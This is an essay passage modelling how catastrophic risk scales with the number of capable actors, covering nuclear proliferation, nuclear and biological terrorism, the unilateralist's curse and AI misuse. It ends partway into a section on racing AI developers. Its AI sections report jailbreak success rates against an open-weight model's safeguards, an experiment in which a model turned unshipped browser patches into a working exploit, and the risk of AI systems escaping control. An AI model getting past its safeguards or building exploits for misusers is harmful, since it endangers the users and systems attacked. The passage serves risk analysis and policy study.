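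Bailo and Goldsmith examined three rivalries separately instead of pooling every pair of countries. For each rivalry, they built an artificial twin, a weighted average of other pairs with similar levels of conflict. They set the weights so that the twin matched the rivalry as closely as possible before both sides had the bomb, then used the twin's later conflict to estimate what would have happened without the second arsenal. India and Pakistan fought more than their twin did. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, though the data covered only a few years after North Korea's first test.

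This design is better for studying the effect of a new nuclear state because it compares each rivalry with a plausible version of the same rivalry in which that state had not acquired weapons. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that the effect varies between rivalries.

The evidence on smaller conflicts is just as mixed. Bell and Miller found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict, but not more wars. They think new possessors widen their interests and quarrel with states they had not fought before, so they expected a nuclear-armed Iran to have new disputes in the Gulf but not to become more aggressive towards Israel. Suh reanalysed their data in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) and found that the effect depended on including every pair of states and ignoring lasting differences between pairs. It was much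 less robust with other methods.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the usual data and found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to engage in them. If this finding holds, deterrence may move some of the violence between nuclear-armed states elsewhere. Those states could benefit from that, but an indirect conflict can still draw them in.

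The effect may also depend on how long a state has had the bomb. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, studied how states respond to military challenges. New possessors were more likely to answer a challenge with force or threats of their own, and their opponents were more likely to do the same to them. Both effects reversed with time. If the same is true of nuclear risk, a tenth possessor would be most dangerous at the start, whereas even the newest of the present nine has had the bomb for twenty years.

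### Why crises are a poor substitute for nuclear use

Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley (2007) came closest to studying numbers directly. Using data on international crises, they counted the nuclear-armed states involved in each. Crises with nuclear-armed participants were more likely to end without violence, and the likelihood of war fell further as the number of such participants rose. A prize jury at PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, described the study as one of very few systematic evaluations of how proliferation affects the outcome of crises.

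This supports Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, but it doesn't show that a world with more possessors has less war. The study compares crises by how many possessors take part, rather than years by how many possessors exist. A tenth possessor could make each crisis safer and still lead to new crises. The result may also partly reflect great powers joining crises to calm them, or staying out of those that look likely to end in war.

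A crisis that ends without war may still have been dangerous. The Cuban missile crisis ended without war, so a study that classifies crises by outcome counts it as a case of restraint. Hellman and Lundgren consider it among the best evidence of danger. Both interpretations are defensible, because the leaders were cautious and the risk was still high.

The record of wars has the same limitation. Statistical studies can estimate roughly how often rivals fight, but they have no cases for estimating the chance that a fight turns nuclear. If wars between nuclear-armed states became half as common but three times as likely to turn nuclear, the studies would show an improvement even though the danger of nuclear war had risen by half. They also leave out the risk of a peacetime launch on a false alarm.

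Most of these studies also use data that stop around 2000, and Bailo and Goldsmith's stop in 2010. India and Pakistan had militarised crises in 2016, 2019 and 2025 (Nautilus Institute, *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, 2026). There are so few serious rivalries between possessors that including those three crises could change the results considerably.

### States that want the bomb

Governments with dangerous enemies are more likely to want nuclear weapons, so states that have them would probably be in more conflicts than other states even if the weapons themselves had no effect.

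Comparing how often states with and without nuclear weapons go to war can be misleading. Suppose states with dangerous enemies have a 2 per cent chance of war each year and all others have a 0.1 per cent chance. The first group then builds nuclear weapons, which cut its risk to 1 per cent, still ten times that of the other states. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that nuclear weapons cause war, even though they halved the risk for the states that built them.

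Beardsley and Asal (2009) tried to allow for this kind of selection in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, a study of all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were less willing to use violence, but that having the bomb made little difference to how often crises occurred. States with a weapons programme but no weapon yet were more prone to crises than other states.

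Other studies also found that the programme years are dangerous. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, found that a state was more likely to be attacked the closer it came to having the bomb, especially in disputes over territory. Sung Chul Jung, using data from 1950 to 2000, found that states developing nuclear weapons became likely targets of preventive attack, and expected states that already had the bomb to be particularly aggressive towards them.

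Sobek and colleagues found that a state's risk of attack dropped sharply once it had the weapon, but not below the risk for states that had never tried to get one. Pessimists can cite the comparison with states that never tried, but it has the same problem as before, because those states probably had fewer enemies. Optimists can cite the drop, but it is hard to apply to the next possessor, because the states that finished their weapons were the ones whose enemies had failed to stop them.

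## Applying the model to terrorism and biotechnology

Researchers can list the nuclear-armed states, but not the terrorist groups that want a nuclear weapon or the people who could one day engineer a dangerous virus. Several researchers have still applied the counting argument to these groups and people, using numbers of actors from two to ten billion. When there are thousands of actors or more, total risk stays low only if the risk from each is tiny, and nobody can measure a risk that small.

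### Two groups and a few attempts

Early models of nuclear theft gave every site with bomb material a fixed chance of losing some, so the risk rose in proportion to the number of sites. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) counted attempts instead, reasoning that few groups would try, and each only occasionally.

His numerical example has two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group can try to get a weapon, or the material for one, in four ways.

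| Route | Chance of choosing it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20 per cent. The group then has a 40 per cent chance of getting a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance of delivering and exploding it, so each attempt has a 5.6 per cent chance of leading to an attack. The yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 per cent, and the risk over ten years is 29 per cent. The yearly risk is more than three times Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, though a single terrorist bomb would do far less damage than most nuclear wars.

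Bunn called these values one plausible set and did not think anyone could calculate the risk reliably. Informed observers at the time put it between 1 and 50 per cent for the coming decade. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, or a rate of 10 to 20 per cent a year for each of two groups, but used a rate of 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. The lower rates give a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 per cent. Twenty years have now passed without a nuclear terrorist attack, but Bunn's own figures gave that outcome a chance of about one in two, so it is only weak evidence against his estimate.

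Doubling the number of groups to four would raise the ten-year risk from 29 to 50 per cent. A tenth nuclear-armed state would affect the risk much less directly, by adding places to steal from and people with access to them. Bunn thought that a site with material for a thousand bombs was hardly more dangerous than one with material for ten, and that thieves would look for the weakest site. A new arsenal therefore matters mainly if it is easier to rob than existing sites. If it raised the chance of a successful insider theft from 30 to 40 per cent, the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to 33 per cent.

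Bunn also used the model to compare policies. Better security at vulnerable sites halves the chance that a theft succeeds and has smaller effects on the black market and the number of attempts. This brings the ten-year risk down to 14 per cent. A counterterrorism campaign that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 per cent less likely to succeed brings it down to about 15 per cent, so the two policies reduce the risk by about the same amount. Bunn's article gives 9.4 per cent for the campaign because it mistakenly takes the 40 per cent off the yearly risk instead of the chance of success per attempt.

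Mueller reached a much lower estimate by dividing the terrorists' task into more steps. In *Atomic Obsession* he listed about twenty barriers a group would have to overcome. Even if the group had a 50 per cent chance at each, its chance of passing all twenty would be about one in a million. Bunn's model has three stages after a group decides to try, with an average chance of about 38 per cent at each.

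Splitting a task into more steps should not lower the estimated chance of completing it. The chance at each step must be the chance for a group that has already passed all the earlier ones, and such a group is probably more capable and luckier than most. If a group that can pass ten barriers would very likely pass the other ten, one in a million is much too low. Bunn's small number of stages makes it easier to overestimate the chance, because a single figure of 40 per cent for building a bomb can hide many difficulties.

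### From two actors to 180,000

John Sotos, a physician in the California National Guard, wanted to know how long civilisations last once biotechnology becomes powerful, partly to explain why nobody has found signs of any others. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, assumed that E actors can each end civilisation, that each has the same chance P of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. Civilisation ends the first time anybody acts. The chance that it survives y years is

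(1 − P)^(E×y)

which is the counting formula again, with E in place of the number of possessors. The median survival time is the number of years after which this chance falls to one half. When P is small, it is about 0.7/(E × P), where 0.7 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The articles listed about 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on at least five articles. With 180,000 actors, civilisation's median survival is 100 years if P is about 4 in 100 million, and 1,000 years if P is a tenth of that.

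These 180,000 people have the training to use a technique that nobody has yet described and that may not exist. Sotos says that far fewer of them are engineering organisms. His E therefore estimates how many capable actors there could be, which makes it more like the 1960 lists of countries that could build a bomb than the list of those that did. E can also grow quickly. If it rises by 2 per cent a year, a median of 100 years shrinks to about 55.

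For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but in his judgement only those two leaders command enough of them to end civilisation. A tenth state with twenty warheads would raise the risk of first use without changing his E, so the number of actors depends on which catastrophe is being modelled.

An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos summarises, gave each of ten billion people a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a biological agent, and produced an average survival of 8,000 years. In Sotos's formula, the same numbers give a thousand attacks a year and a median survival of about six hours.

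The estimates differ mostly because the models use different endpoints. Sotos's model stops at the first attack. In Cooper's, an attack kills half the population on average, and extinction comes only when fewer than 4,000 people are left. Reducing ten billion people to 4,000 takes more than twenty halvings. Each halving also removes half of the potential attackers, and the surviving population grows by 2 per cent a year. Humanity in Cooper's model could spend most of its 8,000 years in ruins, in which case Sotos would count civilisation as having ended almost at once.

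Neither model gives much reason to prefer one value of P to another. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used case studies, comparisons with other crimes and expert opinion to estimate the chance that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. He divided potential attackers into three classes.

| Class | People | Share who could make a virus | Would try in a given year, per million |
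|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 0.03 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Righetti put the risk at 0.15 per cent a year, with a range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, after allowing for operational failures and a one in five chance that an attack spreads. He thought it could reach about 1 per cent if many more people learned the skills from AI systems. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.1 per cent for the present risk.

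In Righetti's model, about 89,000 people are capable of causing an epidemic, and each has roughly a 2 in 100 million chance per year of doing so. That is half the value of P that gives a median of 100 years in Sotos's model, but the harm is much smaller, as Righetti expected such an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people. With Righetti's rate and Sotos's 180,000 actors, the median wait for an epidemic is about 230 years. If one epidemic in a hundred ended civilisation, the median wait for the end of civilisation would be about 23,000 years.

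### Whether a spread of risks shortens survival

Sotos gives every actor the same P and calls this the best case. He argues that any spread of values around the same average would shorten survival. His example is one person who learned the skill in order to end civilisation. That person has a P of 1 and would end it within the year, whatever everyone else did.

Sotos is right about actors who differ from one another, but the example doesn't prove it, because adding that person also raises the average P. With 180,000 actors, one certain attacker makes the average at least one in 180,000, which is about 140 times the 4 in 100 million that Sotos needs for a median of 100 years. A fair comparison keeps the average the same. If all 180,000 actors had a P of one in 180,000, civilisation would have a 63 per cent chance of ending in the first year, compared with 100 per cent if one actor carried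 all of the risk.

As with nuclear-armed states, though, distributing the risk unevenly has a tiny effect when the risks are small. If 180,000 actors each pose an average annual risk of 4 in 100 million, the median survival is about 96 years. Concentrating all of that risk in 1 per cent of them shortens the median by less than two hours.

The claim fails if the spread represents uncertainty about a single P that all the actors share. Suppose everybody's P is 0.4 in 100 million or everybody's is 7.6 in 100 million, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 4 in 100 million, but the median survival time rises from 96 years to about 161, for the same reason that shared uncertainty lowered the risk from nine nuclear-armed states. This kind of uncertainty is surely larger here. Nobody knows whether a civilisation-ending technique is possible, how hard it would be to use, or how good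 the defences would be, and the answers would affect all 180,000 people at once.

Sotos's example of an attacker who is certain to strike points to a weakness in his model, which treats skill and intent as unrelated. If people who want to cause a catastrophe seek out the training, the average P can be higher among the trained than among the public. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited scientists and tried to make biological weapons. Its biological attacks failed, although it had money and years to work on them.

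### A few strong actors or many weak ones

Aum's failure suggests that counting everyone with some relevant knowledge exaggerates the danger. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled an attack as a series of steps, all of which an actor must complete. An actor's chance of completing each step depends on its power, meaning its resources and skill, and follows an S-shaped curve from close to zero for the weakest actors to close to one for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so a handful of actors have a great deal and most have very little.

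In a simplified version, ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, and 100,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance. The table shows how many would succeed, on average, if all of them tried.

| Steps | Strong actors who succeed | Weak actors who succeed | Share of successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1 | 86% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 10 | 40% |
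| 3 | 7.3 | 100 | 7% |

With six steps, the 100,000 weak actors add little to the risk. Removing three steps makes the strong actors slightly more likely to succeed and the weak ones a thousand times more likely. Sandberg and Nelson also found in the full model that a powerful actor is the most likely culprit when there are many steps, but that weaker actors can quickly become the most likely culprits as the number of steps falls. A technology that removes one step can therefore change both the size of the risk and the kind of actor it comes from, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

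They also found that if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the actors most. A weak actor might have a 90 per cent chance at each of three steps and a 1 per cent chance at a fourth. Making the first three certain would raise its overall chance of success by a little over a third, while raising the fourth from 1 to 2 per cent would double it. The hardest step for nuclear terrorists is probably getting the material, which is why Bunn wanted governments to concentrate on guarding it.

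The table assumes that strong and weak actors are equally keen to attack. Governments have more to lose than individuals, so strong actors may try much less often. *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from non-state actors. It acknowledges that bioterrorism has been extremely rare and has done little damage, but attributes this to the technology and predicts that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. This prediction concerns a world in which an attack takes fewer steps, so it is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's result.

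Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since argued in an article that AI companies and those around them focus too much on lone attackers. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes them as saying that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". In Righetti's model, too, the smallest class matters most. Before any allowance for failures, the 150,000 biologists account for about half of the expected attempts, although the other two classes contain 220 million people.

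### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Getting the fissile material has always been the one very hard step in building a nuclear weapon. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a weapon could be made with just glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

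Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom thinks many cities would be destroyed even if governments imposed constant surveillance and executed people on the spot for having the materials.

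The argument depends on what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the small fraction of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one actor in a million belongs to this group, the chance that nine possessors include at least one such person is about one in 110,000. Eight million actors would include eight on average, and the chance of there being none is about one in 3,000. With a handful of possessors, the danger therefore comes mainly from situations that would tempt an ordinary leader to fire, such as the fear that the enemy is about to, whereas with millions of capable actors, the residual would cause a catastrophe even if everyone else showed perfect restraint.

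Bostrom thinks some easily made weapons would end civilisation and others might not. He imagines a small nuclear bomb that five moderately skilled people could build in a year, and thinks most cities might escape. If the same team could instead spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years. Small bombs would have to go off hundreds of times to do that much damage, so it would take hundreds of willing groups rather than one.

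Bostrom considers it an open question whether such a technology is waiting to be discovered. If it is, he thinks the world could protect itself only with far more preventive policing and much stronger global governance, possibly including surveillance of everyone in real time. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that stronger governance brings problems as well as benefits, and that people looking for new reasons to want more of it should look equally hard for new dangers in it. The case for universal surveillance depends heavily on the size of P, as the case for preventive war did. Such surveillance might be justified if it removed a risk of 10 per cent a year, but not if it removed a risk of one in a million.

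### Well-meaning people who decide alone

In Bostrom's story, somebody might publish Szilard's secret with good intentions, perhaps believing that everyone would be safer knowing it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group can do harm this way even if all its members care only about the common good. If each member can act alone on their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should, because one person who overestimates the benefits is enough.

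*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner often pays too much because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the value most.

Suppose N scientists have found the same result, and publishing it would do one unit of net harm. Each estimates the value of publishing, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each publishes if their estimate is above zero, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which is the counting formula with well-meaning scientists in place of possessors. The table also covers the opposite case, in which publishing would do one unit of good, and compares both cases with a majority vote.

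| Scientists | Each decides alone: harmful result published | Each decides alone: useful result withheld | Majority vote: chance of either mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | practically 0% | 0.7% |

A harmful result is much more likely to be published when five scientists each decide alone than when one does, even if none of the five is more careless. Voting combines their information, so it makes them less likely either to publish a harmful result or to withhold a beneficial one. If they can't vote, each can publish only when their estimate of the net benefit is above about 0.8. The five would then publish a harmful result as rarely as one scientist who publishes whenever the estimate is positive.

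The third column shows the main argument against worrying about the curse. When an action is good, having several people who can take it makes it almost certain to get done. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not support their principle of conformity. Many useful discoveries and reforms came from people who went ahead when most others disagreed. But information about a weapon is unusual because scientists who wrongly keep a useful result secret can publish it later, while nobody can withdraw a dangerous result that thousands have read.

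Schubert (2022) lists other decisions of this kind, including leaks about weapons technology, a single country's use of geoengineering against climate change, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The curse is weaker when people's errors are linked. If all five scientists rely on the same study, they will all publish or all hold back, and the chance of the harmful mistake stays at 16 per cent however many scientists there are.

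### Deterrence, attribution and defence

Bunn gave terrorists only a 5 per cent chance of getting a weapon or material from a government, mainly because of deterrence. A government that handed over a bomb would lose control of it. Investigators would have a good chance of tracing the material, and the retaliation would probably destroy the government responsible. That threat could deter a supplier even if the terrorists did not care what happened to them. Bunn made an exception for rulers who expect to fall anyway, the same exception that made Hitler a hard case for Waltz.

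An engineered disease could be harder to trace than a bomb because it might look like a natural outbreak at first, and the attacker could be anywhere by the time doctors noticed it. Governments still disagree about where the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from. Even so, a state might be reluctant to release a contagious disease, since it would probably spread to the state's own population. If Sandberg and Nelson are right that powerful actors are the most likely culprits while an attack still requires many steps, this reluctance addresses much of the danger, but it would not stop a person who wants everyone to die.

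The optimists' argument that new arsenals make existing possessors more careful does not apply to thousands of individuals. India changed its behaviour when Pakistan got the bomb, but biologists do not become more cautious because a stranger has acquired the same skills. If the number of capable people doubles, P, the chance of catastrophic use per person, has to fall by half for total risk to stay the same, and something other than mutual fear has to reduce it.

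Defence could help, and it is more promising against biological threats than against nuclear weapons. A city has very little protection against a nuclear explosion, but people can detect an epidemic early and slow it down. A Geneva Paper from GCSP, a Swiss security policy centre, recommends protective equipment for essential workers and monitoring that could detect any exponentially spreading pathogen. It also proposes a treaty against testing potential pandemic agents, modelled on the bans on nuclear tests.

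Sotos counts defence as a reduction in E, because an actor whose weapon no longer works is not a capable actor. But he doubts that defence can keep up with new pathogens, because each may need its own remedy. Somebody has to develop, manufacture and distribute that remedy before the disease spreads too far, and governments have to decide in time to use it.

The Geneva Paper also says that secure, universal screening of synthetic DNA orders could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If that reduced E a hundredfold, Sotos's median survival of 100 years would rise to 10,000. However, screening does not stop people who are authorised to have the material. If they accounted for a tenth of the original risk, the median would rise only to about 920 years, and they would account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

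## Applying the model to artificial intelligence

Righetti thought the risk of an engineered epidemic could rise several-fold if AI systems taught many more people the skills to cause one. AI would then add capable actors to an existing danger. An AI developer could also cause a catastrophe by building a system it cannot control. Misuse involves millions of possible actors, while loss of control involves only a few companies, so the model needs a separate count of actors for each risk.

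Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons mostly focus on the consequences. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares the two because failures in either could be catastrophic and irreversible, but adds that AI models spread cheaply once released. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has called for an international institution to govern AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That is a good reason not to copy nuclear institutions wholesale. The counting argument could still apply to AI, but only to the extent that the actors' risks are equal, independent, constant and unaffected by the number of actors.

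### One misuser is enough

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, suggest that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what previously took teams of experts and significant resources. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out the fuller argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It holds that AI that is good enough at coding and science could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people want to carry out such attacks that some will try, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. Toner thinks the argument is basically right.

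Suppose 100 million people can use a capable model, one in a million of them tries to cause a catastrophe each year, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. About 100 people try each year, and the yearly risk is just under 10 per cent. If a better model makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to 63 per cent. Ten times as many users with the old model would have the same effect. Somebody will therefore almost certainly try, but the size of the danger depends on how much the model helps them.

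Almost all of those 100 million people pose no risk. As with Sotos's biologists, the concentration of risk in a few people hardly changes the total risk, but it matters for policy. A company that could identify and block the hundred dangerous users would remove the risk without cutting off anyone else. Whether it can do so depends on how people get access to the model.

### Who possesses an AI model

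A model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*.

| Actor | What the actor controls | Who can stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards and the original weights | Governments, if they know about it |
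| Holder of downloaded weights | A copy, including whatever safeguards it has | Hardly anyone |
| User of a hosted model | Only the requests | The company, which can refuse them or close the account |

A user of a hosted model is like Germany, which has American nuclear bombs on its soil but does not control them, while a holder of downloaded weights is much more like a nuclear-armed state. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when powerful models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check what the model is for. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction, treating the release of weights as irreversible, whereas a company can revoke a user's access.

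Someone with only hosted access to a model is still a capable actor if its safeguards are weak, and someone who holds the weights may not be one if the model cannot do much harm. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against protected versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. An American government centre assessed GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities and ranked it first among open-weight models. This supports the paper's account of what the model can do, but not its comparison of the safeguards.

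When a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of actors who have it can go from one to thousands in a day. Nobody knows the exact number, and it is very hard to reduce. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and showed inspectors the results, but nobody can show that every copy of a file has been deleted.

Which actors to count also depends on the catastrophe. Only a developer can lose control of a new system during training, so the number of leading developers matters for that risk. For cyberattacks, the count should include everyone who has downloaded a model's weights and everyone who can get past a hosted model's safeguards.

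### How far open-weight models lag behind

How long a dangerous ability stays with a few companies depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had scored at least as well 93 days earlier.

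The research group Epoch AI and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) both find a similar lag, although Mozilla campaigns for open software. Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model overall | 93 days |
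| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because another 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer. But all the estimated lags are months long, whereas the French bomb came fifteen years after the American one.

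The counting formula assumes that risk stays constant, which is far from true for open-weight models. Even if the same people had access to these models every year, each would have a much more capable one after a year or two.

A developer can try to publish weights without the dangerous abilities, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This may not achieve much, because a model good at writing and analysing software will probably also be fairly good at breaking it. Somebody with the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

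### Restricting access or adapting

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium, tracking where they go so that smugglers cannot divert them. Developers would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft and not publish them. Safeguards would make the models refuse to help with attacks, and companies could cut off users who tried to misuse them.

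If one success is enough for a catastrophe, an obvious response is to reduce the number of people who can attempt it. This has worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons, which still only nine states have. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that enforcing non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation was somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

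Toner accepts the danger but thinks indefinite non-proliferation would be ineffective and very invasive. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models at any time and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it, but the cost of reproducing a fixed ability falls quickly. If that cost starts at a billion dollars and falls by two-thirds a year, it will be under half a million dollars after seven years.

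She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium and less enrichment each year. Inspectors could start by watching large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Tracking chips has the same problem. She thinks export controls can limit who builds a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, but not who puts eight of them in a basement.

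Toner would treat the months or years before an ability spreads as an *adaptation buffer*, a period for preparing defences. Software companies could use the newest models to strengthen their products, and power grid operators could change their security practices. Governments could prepare for biological attacks by investing in broad-spectrum antivirals and the kinds of measures that the Geneva Paper recommends. In terms of the counting formula, Hendrycks and colleagues mainly try to limit the number of capable actors, whereas Toner accepts that the number will grow and tries to lower each actor's chance of success.

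If the number of people with a dangerous ability grows tenfold, their average chance of success has to fall by 90 per cent to keep the risk the same. That might be possible for software, where one patch protects everyone who installs it, but it looks much harder for biology. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive technology because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. The lag of months is also short compared with the years it can take to develop a vaccine or rebuild a factory.

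Toner concedes much of this. She says her approach might fail if AI advances very fast or the defences prove too hard to build, and she does not apply it to AI systems that escape human control. She also supports delaying the release of dangerous abilities to lengthen the buffer. In the short run, she would therefore support some of the same restrictions as Hendrycks and colleagues. They disagree about whether governments should try to maintain the restrictions once the ability has become cheap, and here her argument about cost is strong. Surveillance that could find every capable computer would resemble what Bostrom imagined for easily made nuclear weapons.

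Governments would also need to cooperate, since a model published in one country is soon available in every country. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue on whether their countries could coordinate against such misuse. So far the United States has not restricted open weights even at home; according to Mozilla, it debated a ban in 2026 and declined to adopt one.

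### Many users of one model

Users of the same AI model do not pose independent risks, because they all face the same safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse AI, and any model's safeguards have a 1 per cent chance of failing. If each person uses a different model, and the safeguards fail independently, it is practically certain that at least one person gets through. If they all use the same model, and its safeguards either fail for everybody or hold for everybody, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 get through. The expected number of people who get through is ten in both cases.

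On those figures, a shared model makes a first attack far less likely and a wave of attacks far more likely, as linked risks did for nuclear-armed states. But people who try to defeat safeguards can share what they learn. If each of the 1,000 has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the shared model and publishes any flaw they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent, and all of them can then use that flaw. Each additional searcher therefore increases the risk from all the others, an effect the counting formula leaves out.

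A company that hosts its model can repair such a flaw for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one. Copies of a model can also share faults that nobody is trying to exploit. If one copy behaves dangerously in a rare situation, the others are likely to do the same in that situation, so running a thousand copies does not provide a thousand independent tests.

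Defenders use these models too, so a new possessor can lower the risk from the others. Fasano and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They thought the release of GLM-5.3 helped attackers significantly but could also help people protect their own systems.

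An AI model can find a software weakness so that somebody repairs it before an attack. Nuclear weapons offer no close parallel, because a second arsenal may deter an attacker but does not make cities harder to destroy. However, a repair protects users only once it reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent out. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what the repairs were for and built a working attack that could have stolen files and passwords from someone who merely visited a malicious web page.

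The experiment is fairly good evidence against assuming that equal access favours defenders. Publishing the repair showed attackers where the weakness was, and every user remained exposed until they received the update. The experiment also suggests a remedy, since distributing repairs faster would reduce the risk from every attacker, even if nobody knows how many there are.

### When developers race

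Developers can affect each other's risk even if none of them intends any harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so being careful slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level.

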